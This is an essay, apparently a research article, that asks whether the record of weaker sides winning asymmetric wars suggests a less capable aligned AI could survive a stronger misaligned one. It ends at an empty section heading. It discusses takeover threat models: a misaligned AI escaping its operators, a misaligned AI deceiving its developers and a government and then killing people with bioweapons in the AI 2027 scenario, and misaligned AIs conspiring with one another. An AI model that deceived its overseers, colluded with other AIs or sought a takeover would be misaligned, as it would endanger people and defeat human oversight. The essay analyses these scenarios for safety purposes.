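# Weaker sides that won asymmetric wars, and whether a weaker aligned AI could survive a stronger misaligned one

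## The question, and what "weaker" means

An asymmetric war is a war in which one side has many times the material power of the other. The stronger side usually wins, but less often than the balance of forces would suggest, and it won less often as the twentieth century went on. In the main dataset, weak sides came out ahead in about half of the asymmetric wars that began after 1950. The American war in Vietnam and the French war in Algeria are familiar examples of wars the stronger side lost.

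Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence worry about a similar contest between two AI systems. One does what the people responsible for it want, and the other, which is more capable, does not. If weaker sides often win wars, might the less capable AI survive?

The figures come from the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). He thought that similar dynamics might appear in terrorism, trade wars and labour disputes, but he made no claim about machines. Applying his results to AI is an analogy, and judging it requires knowing what "weaker" and "winning" mean both in war and for AI.

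### Aligned and misaligned AI, and the gap between them

Alignment concerns what an AI system tends to do rather than what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the science, defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Misalignment is a propensity to use them in ways that conflict with these. The report's definition leaves open whose intentions count (the developer's, the user's or society's), so a narrower one is more useful here. An aligned AI pursues what the people it works for (its principals) intend, and a misaligned AI pursues goals they would reject. A bookkeeping system that hides losses because its training rewarded healthy-looking accounts is misaligned, however good it is at bookkeeping.

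*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that people might still control a misaligned AI through sufficient safety measures, though researchers dispute whether any measures would suffice for a highly capable one. The comparison with war applies once those measures have failed and the misaligned AI is acting against people.

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a successfully aligned AI may later become misaligned, especially if it must compete with strong misaligned rivals. The weaker side could therefore lose by becoming misaligned itself, without any rival defeating it.

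Capability lag is how far one AI is behind another, either in time or in what it can do. The research group Epoch AI has measured both for the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, against the best closed models. In the first months of 2026, the open models were behind by four months on average, or 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch likens 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Evidently, "a few months behind" can describe quite different gaps in capability, depending on how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch's figures do not compare aligned AIs with misaligned ones, since an open model may be either, but they do show the scale of the gap between leaders and followers in 2026.

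A less capable aligned AI would face its opponent alongside the people and institutions using it, and they would bring laws, money, power stations and armies. A "lagging defender" is the AI together with all of these, facing a more capable misaligned AI.

### When a lead becomes decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The entry adds that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. This matters for a lagging defender because how much an AI needs in order to take over depends on what everyone else has, including whatever the defender's own AI has given them.

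*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains why some people expect a lead in AI to become an advantage of that kind. They expect that once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the leader's systems will improve themselves faster than the followers' do, and a small head start will grow until nobody can catch up. The leader then applies the same systems to weapons, and at some point it can disable every rival's defences with few resources and little risk to itself. Most who reason this way assume that human operators stay in control of the winning AI. Others expect equally fast progress but think the AI will escape its operators, so the AI itself would hold the advantage.

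Both steps have doubters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that a decisive advantage may require a substantial lead, which may be hard to establish in practice. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, thinks such an advantage is less likely if several projects improve side by side over months or years than if one leaps ahead in days.

The same post offers a more workable test than "world domination". The holder of the advantage must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and it must plausibly be willing to. pimpale includes the second condition because many actors avoid risk or have moral or political limits. For example, a democracy would not accept a bioweapon that spared only a chosen few, though a terrorist group might. The United States showed restraint in the early Cold War. For some years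 after 1945 it alone had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union. Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll.

If a misaligned AI has a decisive strategic advantage and uses it, the defender loses by definition, so the history of guerrilla war can't help. The open questions are whether a defender could survive an AI that is well ahead but lacks a decisive advantage, and how quickly such a lead would become decisive. Even the effect of a very large gap is open to dispute. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) starts from the claim that misalignment and vast disparities in strength do not guarantee catastrophe, then weakens humanity's position step by step to find out what would.

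### How the war data measure strength

Arreguín-Toft needed a measure he could apply to every war from 1800 onward, including poorly documented ones. He defined each side's material power as its population at the start of the war multiplied by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the strong side's figure, because great powers have other commitments and cannot use all their resources against one opponent. He counted a war as asymmetric if the strong side's halved figure was still at least five times the weak side's.

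Take the United States and North Vietnam in 1965:

- United States: 194 million people × 2.5 million troops = 485 trillion, which halves to about 243 trillion.
- North Vietnam: 19 million people × 256,000 troops = about 4.9 trillion.
- Ratio: about 50 to 1.

Arreguín-Toft himself gives 49 to 1 for this pair and 53 to 1 once he adds the allies that sent combat troops.

The units mean nothing in themselves, and the multiplication makes gaps look larger than a plain headcount would. The United States had roughly ten times as many people as North Vietnam and ten times as many troops, which multiplies to a hundred to one, or fifty to one after halving. A country with a little over three times its opponent's population and troops already passes the five-to-one threshold, so some of the wars in the dataset are much less lopsided than Vietnam.

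The measure is also of potential strength, so it counts what a side could have brought to the war, whether or not it did. The United States never sent anything like half its strength to Vietnam. The measure leaves out technology, so the American nuclear arsenal of 1965 adds nothing to the fifty. In the later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft treats technology as something that multiplies or divides power. He concedes that leaving it out causes distortions, with nuclear weapons as one example, though he judges the effect on his overall results to be marginal. He calls his measure imperfect, but he had few alternatives. Gross national product might have been a better yardstick, but nobody kept the figures before the 1920s.

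Arreguín-Toft left out the few wars in which the ratio of forces shifted dramatically towards equality between start and finish, so the weak sides he counted stayed weak. His win rates therefore don't apply to a lagging defender that catches up during the conflict, as one might if its own AI is improving quickly. A defender that falls further behind is closer to the cases he kept, though few states at war have lost ground as fast as an AI developer can.

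### What counts as winning

"The weak side won" can mean at least three things. It may have destroyed the stronger side's ability to keep fighting, denied that side its aim, or simply survived.

Vietnam shows how much these can differ. By Arreguín-Toft's account, American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, but they left in 1973 without securing the viable, independent, noncommunist South Vietnam they had come for. North Vietnam won by denying the United States that aim, though it had failed to beat the American army. The United States never set out to end North Vietnam's existence. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said in 1966 that American objectives did not include destroying or overthrowing the government in Hanoi.

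The Boers, by contrast, fought the British Empire from 1899 to 1902, for much of that time as guerrillas, and lost the independence of both their republics. Arreguín-Toft therefore codes the war as a win for the strong side. But the Boers survived as a people, although as many as 28,000 of their women and children died in British concentration camps.

He codes each war as either a win or a loss for the strong side, and counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses. That is defensible, since a great power that cannot finish off a small opponent has failed at something. But it means that a weak-side "victory" in the data is a strong side's failure to get what it wanted. Lyall and Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* similarly groups governments that grant concessions with those that collapse, since it sets out to explain why states became less likely to defeat insurgents or to avoid meeting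 at least some of their demands. Henry Kissinger applied a similar standard in a 1969 article, writing that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose," as reproduced on the quotation site WIST.

The distinction between defeating an enemy and denying it its aim is sharper for a lagging defender than for most armies. Defeating the misaligned AI would mean shutting it down or bringing it back under control. What counts as denial depends on the AI's aim. If it wants control of the world, then keeping it from a decisive strategic advantage is denial, and a long stalemate would be a success. If it wants something to which people are irrelevant, it might get all of it and leave some people alive. Amadori and colleagues report that those who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI foresee either extinction or permanent disempowerment. Under disempowerment, people would survive without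 having denied the AI its aim, in a world they could no longer steer. Whether the aligned side could survive and whether it could win may therefore have different answers, and the war data mainly bear on whether a stronger side can be kept from its aim.

### Weaker in resources, weaker in thinking

A side can also be weaker in two separate ways. It may have fewer people, soldiers, factories or computers, or it may be worse at thinking, meaning that it is slower to understand what is happening and worse at planning several moves ahead or seeing through a deception.

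Writers on AI risk discuss both kinds of weakness and sometimes distinguish them. In the 2022 essay *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities would still be dangerous, because they could come to outnumber humans and command more resources. Humans would then be weaker in the way the Vietnamese were. *Precedents for the unprecedented* (2026) describes the other kind. Humans dominate the Earth because intelligence let them outcompete physically stronger animals, and the fear is that a superintelligent AI would put humans in the animals' place.

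The war data measure weakness only in resources, as population times troops. Humans did the planning on both sides of every war in the set, and the data give no reason to think that Hanoi's planners were less able than Washington's.

Applied to AI, the measure can give the wrong answer about which side is weaker. When a misaligned AI first acted against people, it might have almost no population or army, while the defenders had billions of people and every army on Earth. By Arreguín-Toft's arithmetic, the defenders would be overwhelmingly the stronger side. They would be weaker only in thinking, the kind of weakness that most directly affects whether a defender could choose how to fight.

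### Three explanations for why weak sides win

Arreguín-Toft explains weaker-side victories by a mismatch in strategy. A strong side that tries to destroy the enemy's army tends to lose to an opponent that avoids battle and wears down the strong side's will to fight, because the strong side has too few targets for its extra power.

Terrain matters because guerrillas need a sanctuary where the strong side cannot or will not follow. The sanctuary may be physical, such as a swamp, forest or mountain range, or political, such as the far side of a friendly neighbour's border.

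The third explanation, staying power, goes back to Andrew Mack's 1975 article *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. Mack argues that the big power's survival is not at stake, so the war competes with its other goals, and without a quick victory its public or elites eventually force it to stop.

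## How often weaker sides have won, and how firm the figures are

Mismatched strategies, terrain and staying power are explanations for a pattern found in a list of wars. Arreguín-Toft drew most of the list from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of wars since 1816, and filled gaps from histories of guerrilla fighting. He included only wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. After he applied the five-to-one rule, 197 wars remained in the 2001 article and 200 in the 2005 book.

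In the book, the weaker side won 28.5 percent of the 200 wars. Arreguín-Toft then split the record into half-centuries and gave percentages for each. The numbers of wins below are calculated from those percentages.

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 4 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 16 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 15 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 22 | 51.2% |

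He reports the same trend when he divides the data into ten-year or five-year periods. The trend puzzled him because every war in the table passes the same test of lopsidedness. If strength alone decided wars, the results should not have changed over time.

### Stalemates and a short last period

The last row, which is the one people quote, depends on counting stalemates and unfinished wars against the strong side. The Correlates of War project keeps such endings separate, and its *Inter StateWars Codebook* (2023) has eight codes for how a war turned out for each state, including compromise, stalemate and a conflict that continues below the level of war.

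The appendix to the 2001 article lists 45 wars that began in 1950 or later, 44 of them with an outcome. The strong side failed to win 23 of those 44, or 52 percent, which is close to the book's figure. The appendix does not mark which of the 23 were stalemates, so readers have to judge. Korea is the clearest case, and *Steps to War Assignment and Instructions*, a teaching exercise built on war data, lists it as a stalemate. Three others ended with the two sides about where they had started: the war between India and Pakistan in 1965, the Israeli-Egyptian fighting of 1969–70, and the border clashes between China and Vietnam in 1985–87.

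Without those four, weaker sides won 19 of 40, or just under 48 percent. Cyprus could also be excluded, since Britain conceded independence but the rebels did not get the union with Greece they were fighting for. That leaves 18 of 39, or 46 percent. Either way, the share falls from about half to slightly less than half, which gives stronger sides a narrow majority again. Twelve of the 23 wins would have to be stalemates to lower the figure to the previous half-century's 34.9 percent, and it is hard to find close to that many.

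The small number of wars is a bigger worry. If the 43 wars are treated as a sample of the wars that might have happened, the true rate behind the 51.2 percent could be anywhere from about 37 to 65 percent. Weaker sides won seven more wars in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first, and a gap that size would occur by chance about one time in eight. The rise across the whole two centuries, from 4 wins in 34 wars to 22 in 43, is much firmer, because a rise that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

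The count also depends on when a war is taken to have ended and who is judged to have won. Britain crushed the Mau Mau rising in Kenya by 1956 and left the country in 1963, and Arreguín-Toft's appendix codes the war as a win for the strong side. France crushed the main rebel movement in Cameroon and granted independence to the movement's rivals in 1960, but the appendix codes that war as a loss for the strong side. Two more of the 23 weak-side wins did not last. The appendix lists the Tamil rebellion in Sri Lanka as ending in 1990 and the Russian war in Chechnya as ending in 1996, both as failures for the strong side. The Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, and Russia went back into Chechnya in 1999 and subdued it. Recoding both conflicts by their later outcomes lowers the count from 23 to 21 of 44.

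Other datasets have the same problem. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reran several published studies of civil war and found that important results depended heavily on how the researchers had coded the wars, including how they decided when one war ended and the next began.

### Who the weak winners were

Many of the weaker sides that won were guerrillas, but by Arreguín-Toft's measure a small country with a much better army also counts as weak.

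The appendix records the Second Opium War of 1856–60 as a defeat for the strong side. Britain and France won that war, so the strong side must be China, with its enormous population. The appendix also counts Japan as the weaker side in its victories over China in 1894–95, over Russia in 1904–05 and in Manchuria in the early 1930s, and Israel as the weaker side in its 1967 victory. These winners had better weapons, better-run armies or both, and they beat larger opponents in open battle rather than through guerrilla war or by waiting for the enemy's public to lose heart.

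In perhaps half a dozen to a dozen of these wars, a side with few people and superior skill defeated a populous opponent. That is too few to account for the trend, but these winners look more like a misaligned AI than like a lagging defender. The overall win rate is therefore less encouraging for the defender, because it counts as wins some wars that the defender's counterpart lost.

The data also leave out wars that ended too quickly to reach 1,000 battle deaths. Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 with almost no deaths, and Azerbaijan overran the Armenian enclave of Nagorno-Karabakh in about a day in September 2023, with a few hundred killed. The stronger side won completely in both cases. The threshold must have excluded cases like these, in which the weaker side collapsed or gave up, in every period. Arreguín-Toft also notes that many civil and colonial wars left no record of the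 forces committed or the strategies used.

A list of wars thus includes only cases in which the weaker side could put up a fight. The true share of confrontations that weaker sides win must be lower than 28.5 percent, though nobody can say by how much. This complicates the comparison with AI, because those who fear a decisive strategic advantage mostly expect the weaker side to collapse quickly rather than put up a fight.

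### The count of insurgencies

Lyall and Wilson built a separate dataset, published in 2009, and got a similar trend from it. Theirs covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, and an insurgency had to meet three conditions:

- A non-state group fought the government in power, or an occupier, over political aims.
- The group used guerrilla methods, meaning small mobile units that avoided direct battle and tried to win over at least part of the population.
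- At least 1,000 people died in battle, with at least 100 casualties on each side.

Nearly half of these cases, 135, appear in none of the four standard datasets Lyall and Wilson started from. They apply no five-to-one rule and criticise Arreguín-Toft's cut-off as arbitrary. They also object that he pools conventional wars, urban revolts and guerrilla wars, in which success may have different causes.

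Great powers defeated insurgents in nearly 81 percent of cases before the First World War and in 40 percent afterwards. The rate for other states fell from 80 percent to 33 percent. This list counts concessions such as regional autonomy or cabinet seats against the government, so the later figures do not mean that insurgents took power in 60 or 67 percent of cases. It also leaves out conflicts still unresolved at the start of 2006, which Arreguín-Toft would have counted against the strong side. The best reason to believe in the decline is that both lists show it despite their very different rules.

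Lyall and Wilson found 105 nineteenth-century cases. They think this is surely too few, especially of wars in which a government wiped out the rebels and their society. Adding more of these wars would raise governments' already high win rate for that period and make the later fall steeper.

### Do mechanised armies know less?

Lyall and Wilson attribute the fall to a change in how armies supply themselves. Until the First World War, armies got most of their food and fodder by buying, requisitioning or stealing it locally. Soldiers therefore had to deal with local people every day, and they learned the language, the local feuds and who was related to whom. These armies were often brutal, but they knew whom to punish or pay.

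From about 1917, armies moved in vehicles. Their fuel and spare parts came from home, many soldiers drove or repaired machines instead of walking, and the troops lived on large bases. Such an army wins battles against other armies but has trouble telling insurgents from their neighbours, so it punishes the wrong people, and some of them join the insurgents.

To test this, Lyall and Wilson measured soldiers per armoured vehicle in each state's forces the year before the war, so that the war could not affect the figure. For wars after 1917, they controlled for outside support, type of government, terrain and other factors. Moving from the least mechanised quarter of armies to the most mechanised cut the government's expected chance of winning by about 50 percent, with a wide margin of error, from 7 to 89 percent. More mechanised armies did worse even within the same decade, which changes over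 time alone can't easily explain.

A second measure is helicopter use. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters in a war won 4 of 32 wars, while the rest won 41 of 103. But governments presumably send helicopters to wars that are going badly, so some of that difference may not come from the helicopters' effect on the army. The first measure avoids this problem.

Two other factors had effects at least as large. An insurgency with both foreign aid and a refuge across the border cut the government's chances of winning by an estimated 87 percent, and being a foreign occupier cut them by 59 percent. Before 1918, states with a larger share of the world's military and economic resources were more likely to beat insurgents. After 1918, a larger share no longer predicted success.

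Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04. The 4th Infantry Division had about ten soldiers for every armoured vehicle, while the 101st Air Assault Division had about 68 per vehicle, counting unarmoured Humvees. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, most of them on foot, and learned who the local sheikhs and shopkeepers were. The 4th's task force had 75 percent more soldiers but averaged 169 patrols, mostly in vehicles. Lyall and Wilson judge the 101st a relative success and the 4th a relative failure.

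The comparison is suggestive at best, as the two researchers themselves say. The 4th Infantry Division's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region. The interview evidence comes from 25 soldiers and marines, and one of the researchers had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans.

Later work gives the theory mixed support. If mechanised armies can't tell insurgents from civilians, we would expect them to kill more civilians. But Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed in conflicts from 1989 to 2016. Van Wie and Jacob Walden compared different kinds of force using the rotation of American and British units through Iraq. They concluded that how a unit uses its equipment has to be considered along with how much it has, since a mechanised battalion can also patrol on foot.

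If the theory is nonetheless right, guerrillas did well in the twentieth century partly because their opponents knew little about the people around them. Lyall and Wilson don't discuss AI, but an AI able to read intercepted messages and camera feeds in bulk, in any language, might know a population better than any occupying army has. A defender could not then rely on its opponent's ignorance.

### Did colonial politics change instead?

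MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, rejects both explanations based on armies and their doctrines and those based on the insurgents' weapons and motivation. He argues that the politics around the fighting changed while the fighting itself stayed fundamentally the same.

In the nineteenth century a colonial power had the will to fight, rivals who mostly left it alone, local allies to govern through, and freedom to choose which wars to fight. These advantages gave it time to absorb setbacks. By the mid-twentieth century the public at home was apathetic, a superpower was often hostile, the local allies were disappearing, and the empire had fewer options. Colonies were also less profitable, and fewer people thought it legitimate to hold them.

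The case list in Arreguín-Toft's article fits this quite well. Nine of the wars that began in 1950 or later were fought by Britain, France or Portugal to hold a colony or protectorate. According to the appendix, the colonial power won only in Kenya and lost in Tunisia, Morocco, Algeria, Cyprus, Cameroon, Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique. Without these nine wars, the weaker side's share of wins since 1950 falls from 52 percent to 43 percent (15 of 35).

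Weaker sides won 16 wars in the second half of the nineteenth century and 15 in the first half of the twentieth, while strong sides' wins fell from 62 to 28. Much of the rise in weaker sides' win rate came from the disappearance of wars that strong sides used to win, many of them colonial conquests and suppressions of revolts. This is roughly what one would expect if empires could no longer choose easy wars.

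But colonial politics can't explain everything. Weaker sides still won 43 percent of the remaining wars, up from 12 percent at the start of the nineteenth century. In Lyall and Wilson's data, success also fell just as far for states that were not great powers, most of which had no colonies to lose. MacDonald's supporters could answer that many of these were new and fragile states left behind by the empires. Lyall and Wilson at least partly checked for this by adding a marker for wars that broke out in the first two years after independence, which made no significant difference to the result.

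Arreguín-Toft anticipated the objection that colonial wars might be a special case. He replied that whatever made them special would still have to be strong enough to cancel out a huge advantage in power. This is a fair point against the view that power decides wars, but it doesn't answer MacDonald, who offers an account of what made colonial wars special.

The disagreement matters for a lagging defender, which might be able to copy a better way of fighting. But if weaker sides gained because people in France and Portugal stopped wanting an empire, a similar gain would depend on the stronger side changing what it wants. Arreguín-Toft mainly credits strategy, and reports that weaker sides won 63 percent of wars in which the two sides fought in opposite ways. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan stresses what the stronger side was trying to achieve.

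### Afghanistan, Ukraine and other recent wars

The half-century table stops in 1999, but the overall figure of 28.5 percent includes two later wars, Afghanistan and Iraq. The four periods contain 57 weak-side wins, and 28.5 percent of 200 wars is also 57, so Arreguín-Toft must have counted both later wars as strong-side victories. That was reasonable given what was known in the early 2000s, since American-led forces had toppled both governments within weeks.

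Afghanistan now has to be counted as a weak-side win, and it is among the clearest cases. The Taliban fought on as guerrillas for almost twenty years, with a refuge in Pakistan. The United States agreed in February 2020 to withdraw, and the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, before the last American troops had left. Recoding this war raises the total to 58 of 200, or 29 percent. Iraq is harder to classify. The Americans fought insurgents for years and withdrew in 2011, leaving the new political order in place, so a coder could still defend calling it a strong-side win.

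The following codings apply Arreguín-Toft's rules to wars he did not score.

**Ukraine.** When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, it had roughly 145 million people and 900,000 troops, and Ukraine had a little over 40 million people and about 200,000 troops. After halving Russia's figure, the ratio is a little under eight to one, which is high enough to count as asymmetric. Russia failed to take Kyiv and pulled back from it within weeks. Under these rules, Russia wins only if it gets what it was fighting for, so an unfinished war, a ceasefire along the front or a stalemate would all count as a loss.

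But Ukraine also mobilised, and by the third year it had about 800,000 people under arms and the ratio had fallen to about three to one. A strict coder applying the rule that excludes such shifts might drop Ukraine from the list.

Israel set out in October 2023 to destroy Hamas, a far weaker opponent. Hamas was battered but still existed at the ceasefire of October 2025. If the war is judged at that point, the scoring rules count it as a win for the weaker side, because Israel had not achieved its aim. By then Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 60,000 dead, and most of the territory was in ruins. A win under these rules is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone would want to be in the weaker side's position.

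Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria held out against rebels for more than thirteen years with Russian and Iranian help. It then fell in less than two weeks at the end of 2024, when a rebel army advanced from the north-west while his backers were busy elsewhere. The government was probably well over five times as strong on paper as the rebels who beat it, so this too is a win for the weaker side.

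These wars are all prominent, and people remember upsets. To add a fifth row to the table, someone would have to score every asymmetric war since 2000, including obscure ones in which an army put down a rebellion.

Over the full two centuries, though, weaker sides lost more often than they won in both datasets. Strong sides won 143 of Arreguín-Toft's 200 wars, and governments defeated a little over half of Lyall and Wilson's 286 insurgencies. The strong side's record worsened a great deal in the twentieth century in both datasets. In Lyall and Wilson's sample of insurgencies after 1945, governments won only 45 of 135. The other 90 include compromises as well as insurgent victories, just as Arreguín-Toft's 51.2 percent includes Korea, but outright victory for the weaker side still became much more common than it had been in 1850.

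## The case that a less capable defender can survive

People who think a less capable aligned AI could survive a stronger misaligned one usually argue from the balance of computing power, the spread of defensive technology, and how little intelligence can do by itself, and rarely from the history of wars. No published author seems to have applied the findings on asymmetric wars to a lagging defender. Goldstein comes fairly close in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, where he uses the theory that wars happen when two sides fail to strike a bargain to examine how likely a war between AI and humanity is. He doesn't cover the record of who wins lopsided wars. Weisiger (2025) cites Afghanistan and Iraq in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, but his subject is a state that owns a powerful AI. The comparison between guerrillas and a lagging defender is therefore an inference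 that none of these writers has endorsed.

They also differ in how far behind the defender can be, and some of their arguments work only if the defenders together are the stronger side.

### Relative power

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, ends his January 2025 essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, on the blog Windows on Theory, by claiming that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. His example is North Korea, which he says is estimated to have more than 50 nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and probably has chemical and biological weapons too. A country with that arsenal might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea today is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per head. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile actor can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's rather than its absolute power.

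He applies this to AI by treating intelligence as roughly proportional to computing power, or compute. Attackers and defenders each use some of the world's compute, and the rest goes to neutral purposes such as making money. The world is reasonably orderly now because it spends far more on police, armies and safety than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on harm. Better AI makes each unit of compute more effective for both sides, so the present order should hold as long as the defenders' intelligence exceeds the attackers'.

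Barak's argument requires aligned superintelligences to dominate the unaligned ones. If there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, he writes, "we'd be doomed". In the LessWrong comments on his essay, *Six thoughts on AI safety*, he suggested that the misaligned side should be as outmatched as North Korea is by the United States, and that rough parity, like that between American and Russian nuclear forces, would not be good enough. He also imagined 50 biologists trying to cause as much damage as possible while 5,000 others tried to foresee and prepare for it, and he thought the 5,000 would have a good chance.

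So Barak assumes the defenders have the advantage, perhaps by a hundred to one. In the terms of the war data, they are the strong side, and he predicts that the strong side will keep winning. The rising share of weak-side victories, if anything, counts against that prediction. His own example has survived for more than seventy years against a vastly richer enemy, partly because the losses from attacking it would be too great.

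Barak's argument still gives some reason to think a lagging defender can survive, because no single defender has to match the misaligned AI. Suppose the most capable system in the world is misaligned and runs on 1 percent of all compute, while somewhat less capable aligned systems run on 50 percent. By Barak's sum, the defenders are far ahead. But this holds only if intelligence adds up across many systems, and it may not. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people in a single game of chess over the internet, although it took him 62 moves. His opponents voted on each move, with strong young players advising them.

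Barak expects aligned AIs to discover any dangerous technology first, which would give them time to prepare. But if the misaligned AI is the better researcher, it may well discover the technology first.

### Are large attacks harder than small ones?

Barak has other reasons for optimism that depend less on who is ahead. He thinks the effort an attacker needs rises faster than the damage, so that killing 99 percent of people might be ten times harder than killing 90 percent. He also doubts that a shortage of intelligence is what usually holds attackers back. Pearl Harbor, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 all succeeded, and in each case better information and judgement would have helped the defender most. (He adds that the attackers might never have tried if they had been better at working out the consequences.)

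Ryan Greenblatt, who works on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, disputed the numbers in the same discussion. He estimated that going from 90 to 99 percent would about double the difficulty, and said an AI trying to take over might not need to go beyond 90. His main example was mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. He guessed that 50 experts aiming at maximum damage could in principle build them, and that more than 5,000 might be needed to keep deaths below 30 percent, because antibiotics for people would not save the plants. That ratio would exceed Barak's hundred-to-one margin. Another commenter thought mirror bacteria would be too hard to make and that people could eventually counter them. Barak said he was no expert in biology and knew little about mirror bacteria, but had seen no reason to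 think the attackers' advantage was infinite.

Greenblatt nonetheless agreed with the broad conclusion. He thought winning a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans, was "potentially doable", and that much would depend on which AIs the defenders could trust. He also guessed that defenders would not be at much of a disadvantage once technology reached its limits. But he thought defence might require very burdensome measures, such as having everyone live inside a high-security biological laboratory.

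*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* tries to assess this balance one domain at a time. It considers unaligned or hostile AI capable of a takeover against aligned AI of the same class, so it allows for little or no gap in capability. It identifies layered defence as the most promising approach, since each layer has holes but the holes seldom line up. Even between equals, it concludes that the balance remains uncertain and that humanity might face an existential threat after solving alignment. A defender one class below its opponent can't expect better odds.

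### Whether misaligned AIs would fight as one

Barak's sum also looks better for the defender if the misaligned AIs do not pool their strength. The researcher Tom Davidson has argued that they might not, in a discussion Daniel Kokotajlo started under a repost of a Vitalik Buterin essay. If several misaligned AIs are planning a takeover, any one of them could report the others to humans in return for a reward. He thinks humans would have an advantage in making such deals because they can use courts and contracts to make promises they mean to keep. An AI that is breaking the law and deceiving people to seize power gives its fellow conspirators little reason to trust it.

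*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* describes a scenario in which people live under an AI too powerful for them to punish. That AI has to compete with other AIs for what people produce, which gives it a reason to leave them something.

Neither idea requires the defender to be nearly as capable as its opponent. Davidson's does require people to be able to tell which AI is telling the truth, and another participant, Lukas Finnveden, expects them to lose that ability once AIs are capable enough. Finnveden also doubts that humans would credibly offer AIs a large enough share of future resources. Davidson answers that an AI which cares less and less about each extra unit of wealth might settle for a modest amount, and that a few people could make the offer without everyone's agreement. An AI that always wants more could require a very large share.

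### Defenders would have new technology too

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies to the *AI 2027* scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's darker ending, a misaligned AI wins the trust of the company that built it and of the American government. It then combines with its Chinese counterpart into a system called Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Buterin accepts most of the story for the sake of argument but disputes this ending.

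Buterin objects that in the scenario the leading AI quickly gains godlike economic and destructive powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet in the same scenario, by 2029 medicine has cured cancer and ageing, and people can upload their minds to computers. He finds it implausible that a world with such medicine would be unable to deal with a virus. He argues that machines sequencing viruses from the environment in real time would give early warning, even of several pathogens and chemicals that become dangerous only in combination, and that filters and lamps in buildings would slow the spread. He would also expect people by then to have a wearable device that could make treatments on the spot and inject them.

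Buterin bases his estimate of how quickly defenses could be installed on the scenario itself. He writes that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can surely put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. Of the arguments on this side, this one comes closest to describing a lagging defender, because the second-strongest AI only has to do an easier job than the strongest.

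He argues that wiping out humanity would be much harder than the scenario suggests, though a biological war waged by AI would still be extremely dangerous. His case depends on police forces and other physical security not all being controlled by the same AI, and on individuals having AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. He would rather make potential victims hard to hurt than rely on a central guardian that hunts for threats, since a powerful AI could take over the guardian and use it to attack.

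In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepted part of this. He said that real events would probably be messier than the simplified scenario, and agreed that a friendly AI at a rival company could prepare countermeasures in time against any particular form of attack. The disagreement was over how far behind that friendly AI could be. Kokotajlo feared that an AI six months behind would lose. He would have been more hopeful if several American companies had stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned AI. Davidson thought six months would be fine, because building the physical means of a takeover would take years. Epoch measured a lag of about four months between open and closed models in early 2026, which falls between the two figures, but it compared different competitors and much weaker systems.

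How much a lag of six months costs depends on how AI improves. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Buterin distinguished three cases:

- **Exponential growth.** If every AI improves at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio between them never changes. With capability doubling every six months, a defender six months behind always has half of what the leader has.
- **Faster than exponential.** If the growth rate itself rises as the AIs get better, the leader's ratio keeps increasing. Take a simple curve on which capability is proportional to one divided by the time left before an explosion, with a follower six months behind. When the leader has twelve months left, it is 1.5 times as capable as the follower. With six months left it is twice as capable, and with one month left seven times.
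- **A sudden leap.** Whoever discovers some large improvement, such as a hundredfold gain in compute, applies it at once, uses it to find the other improvements before anyone else, and takes over.

Buterin's argument is strongest in the first case. The second can also leave enough time if the defensive work is mostly physical and starts early, because filtering out a virus doesn't require as much intelligence as designing it. In the third, which he calls the worst case, the second-strongest AI may no longer be free to install any defenses.

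### What competition does to a perfect intelligence

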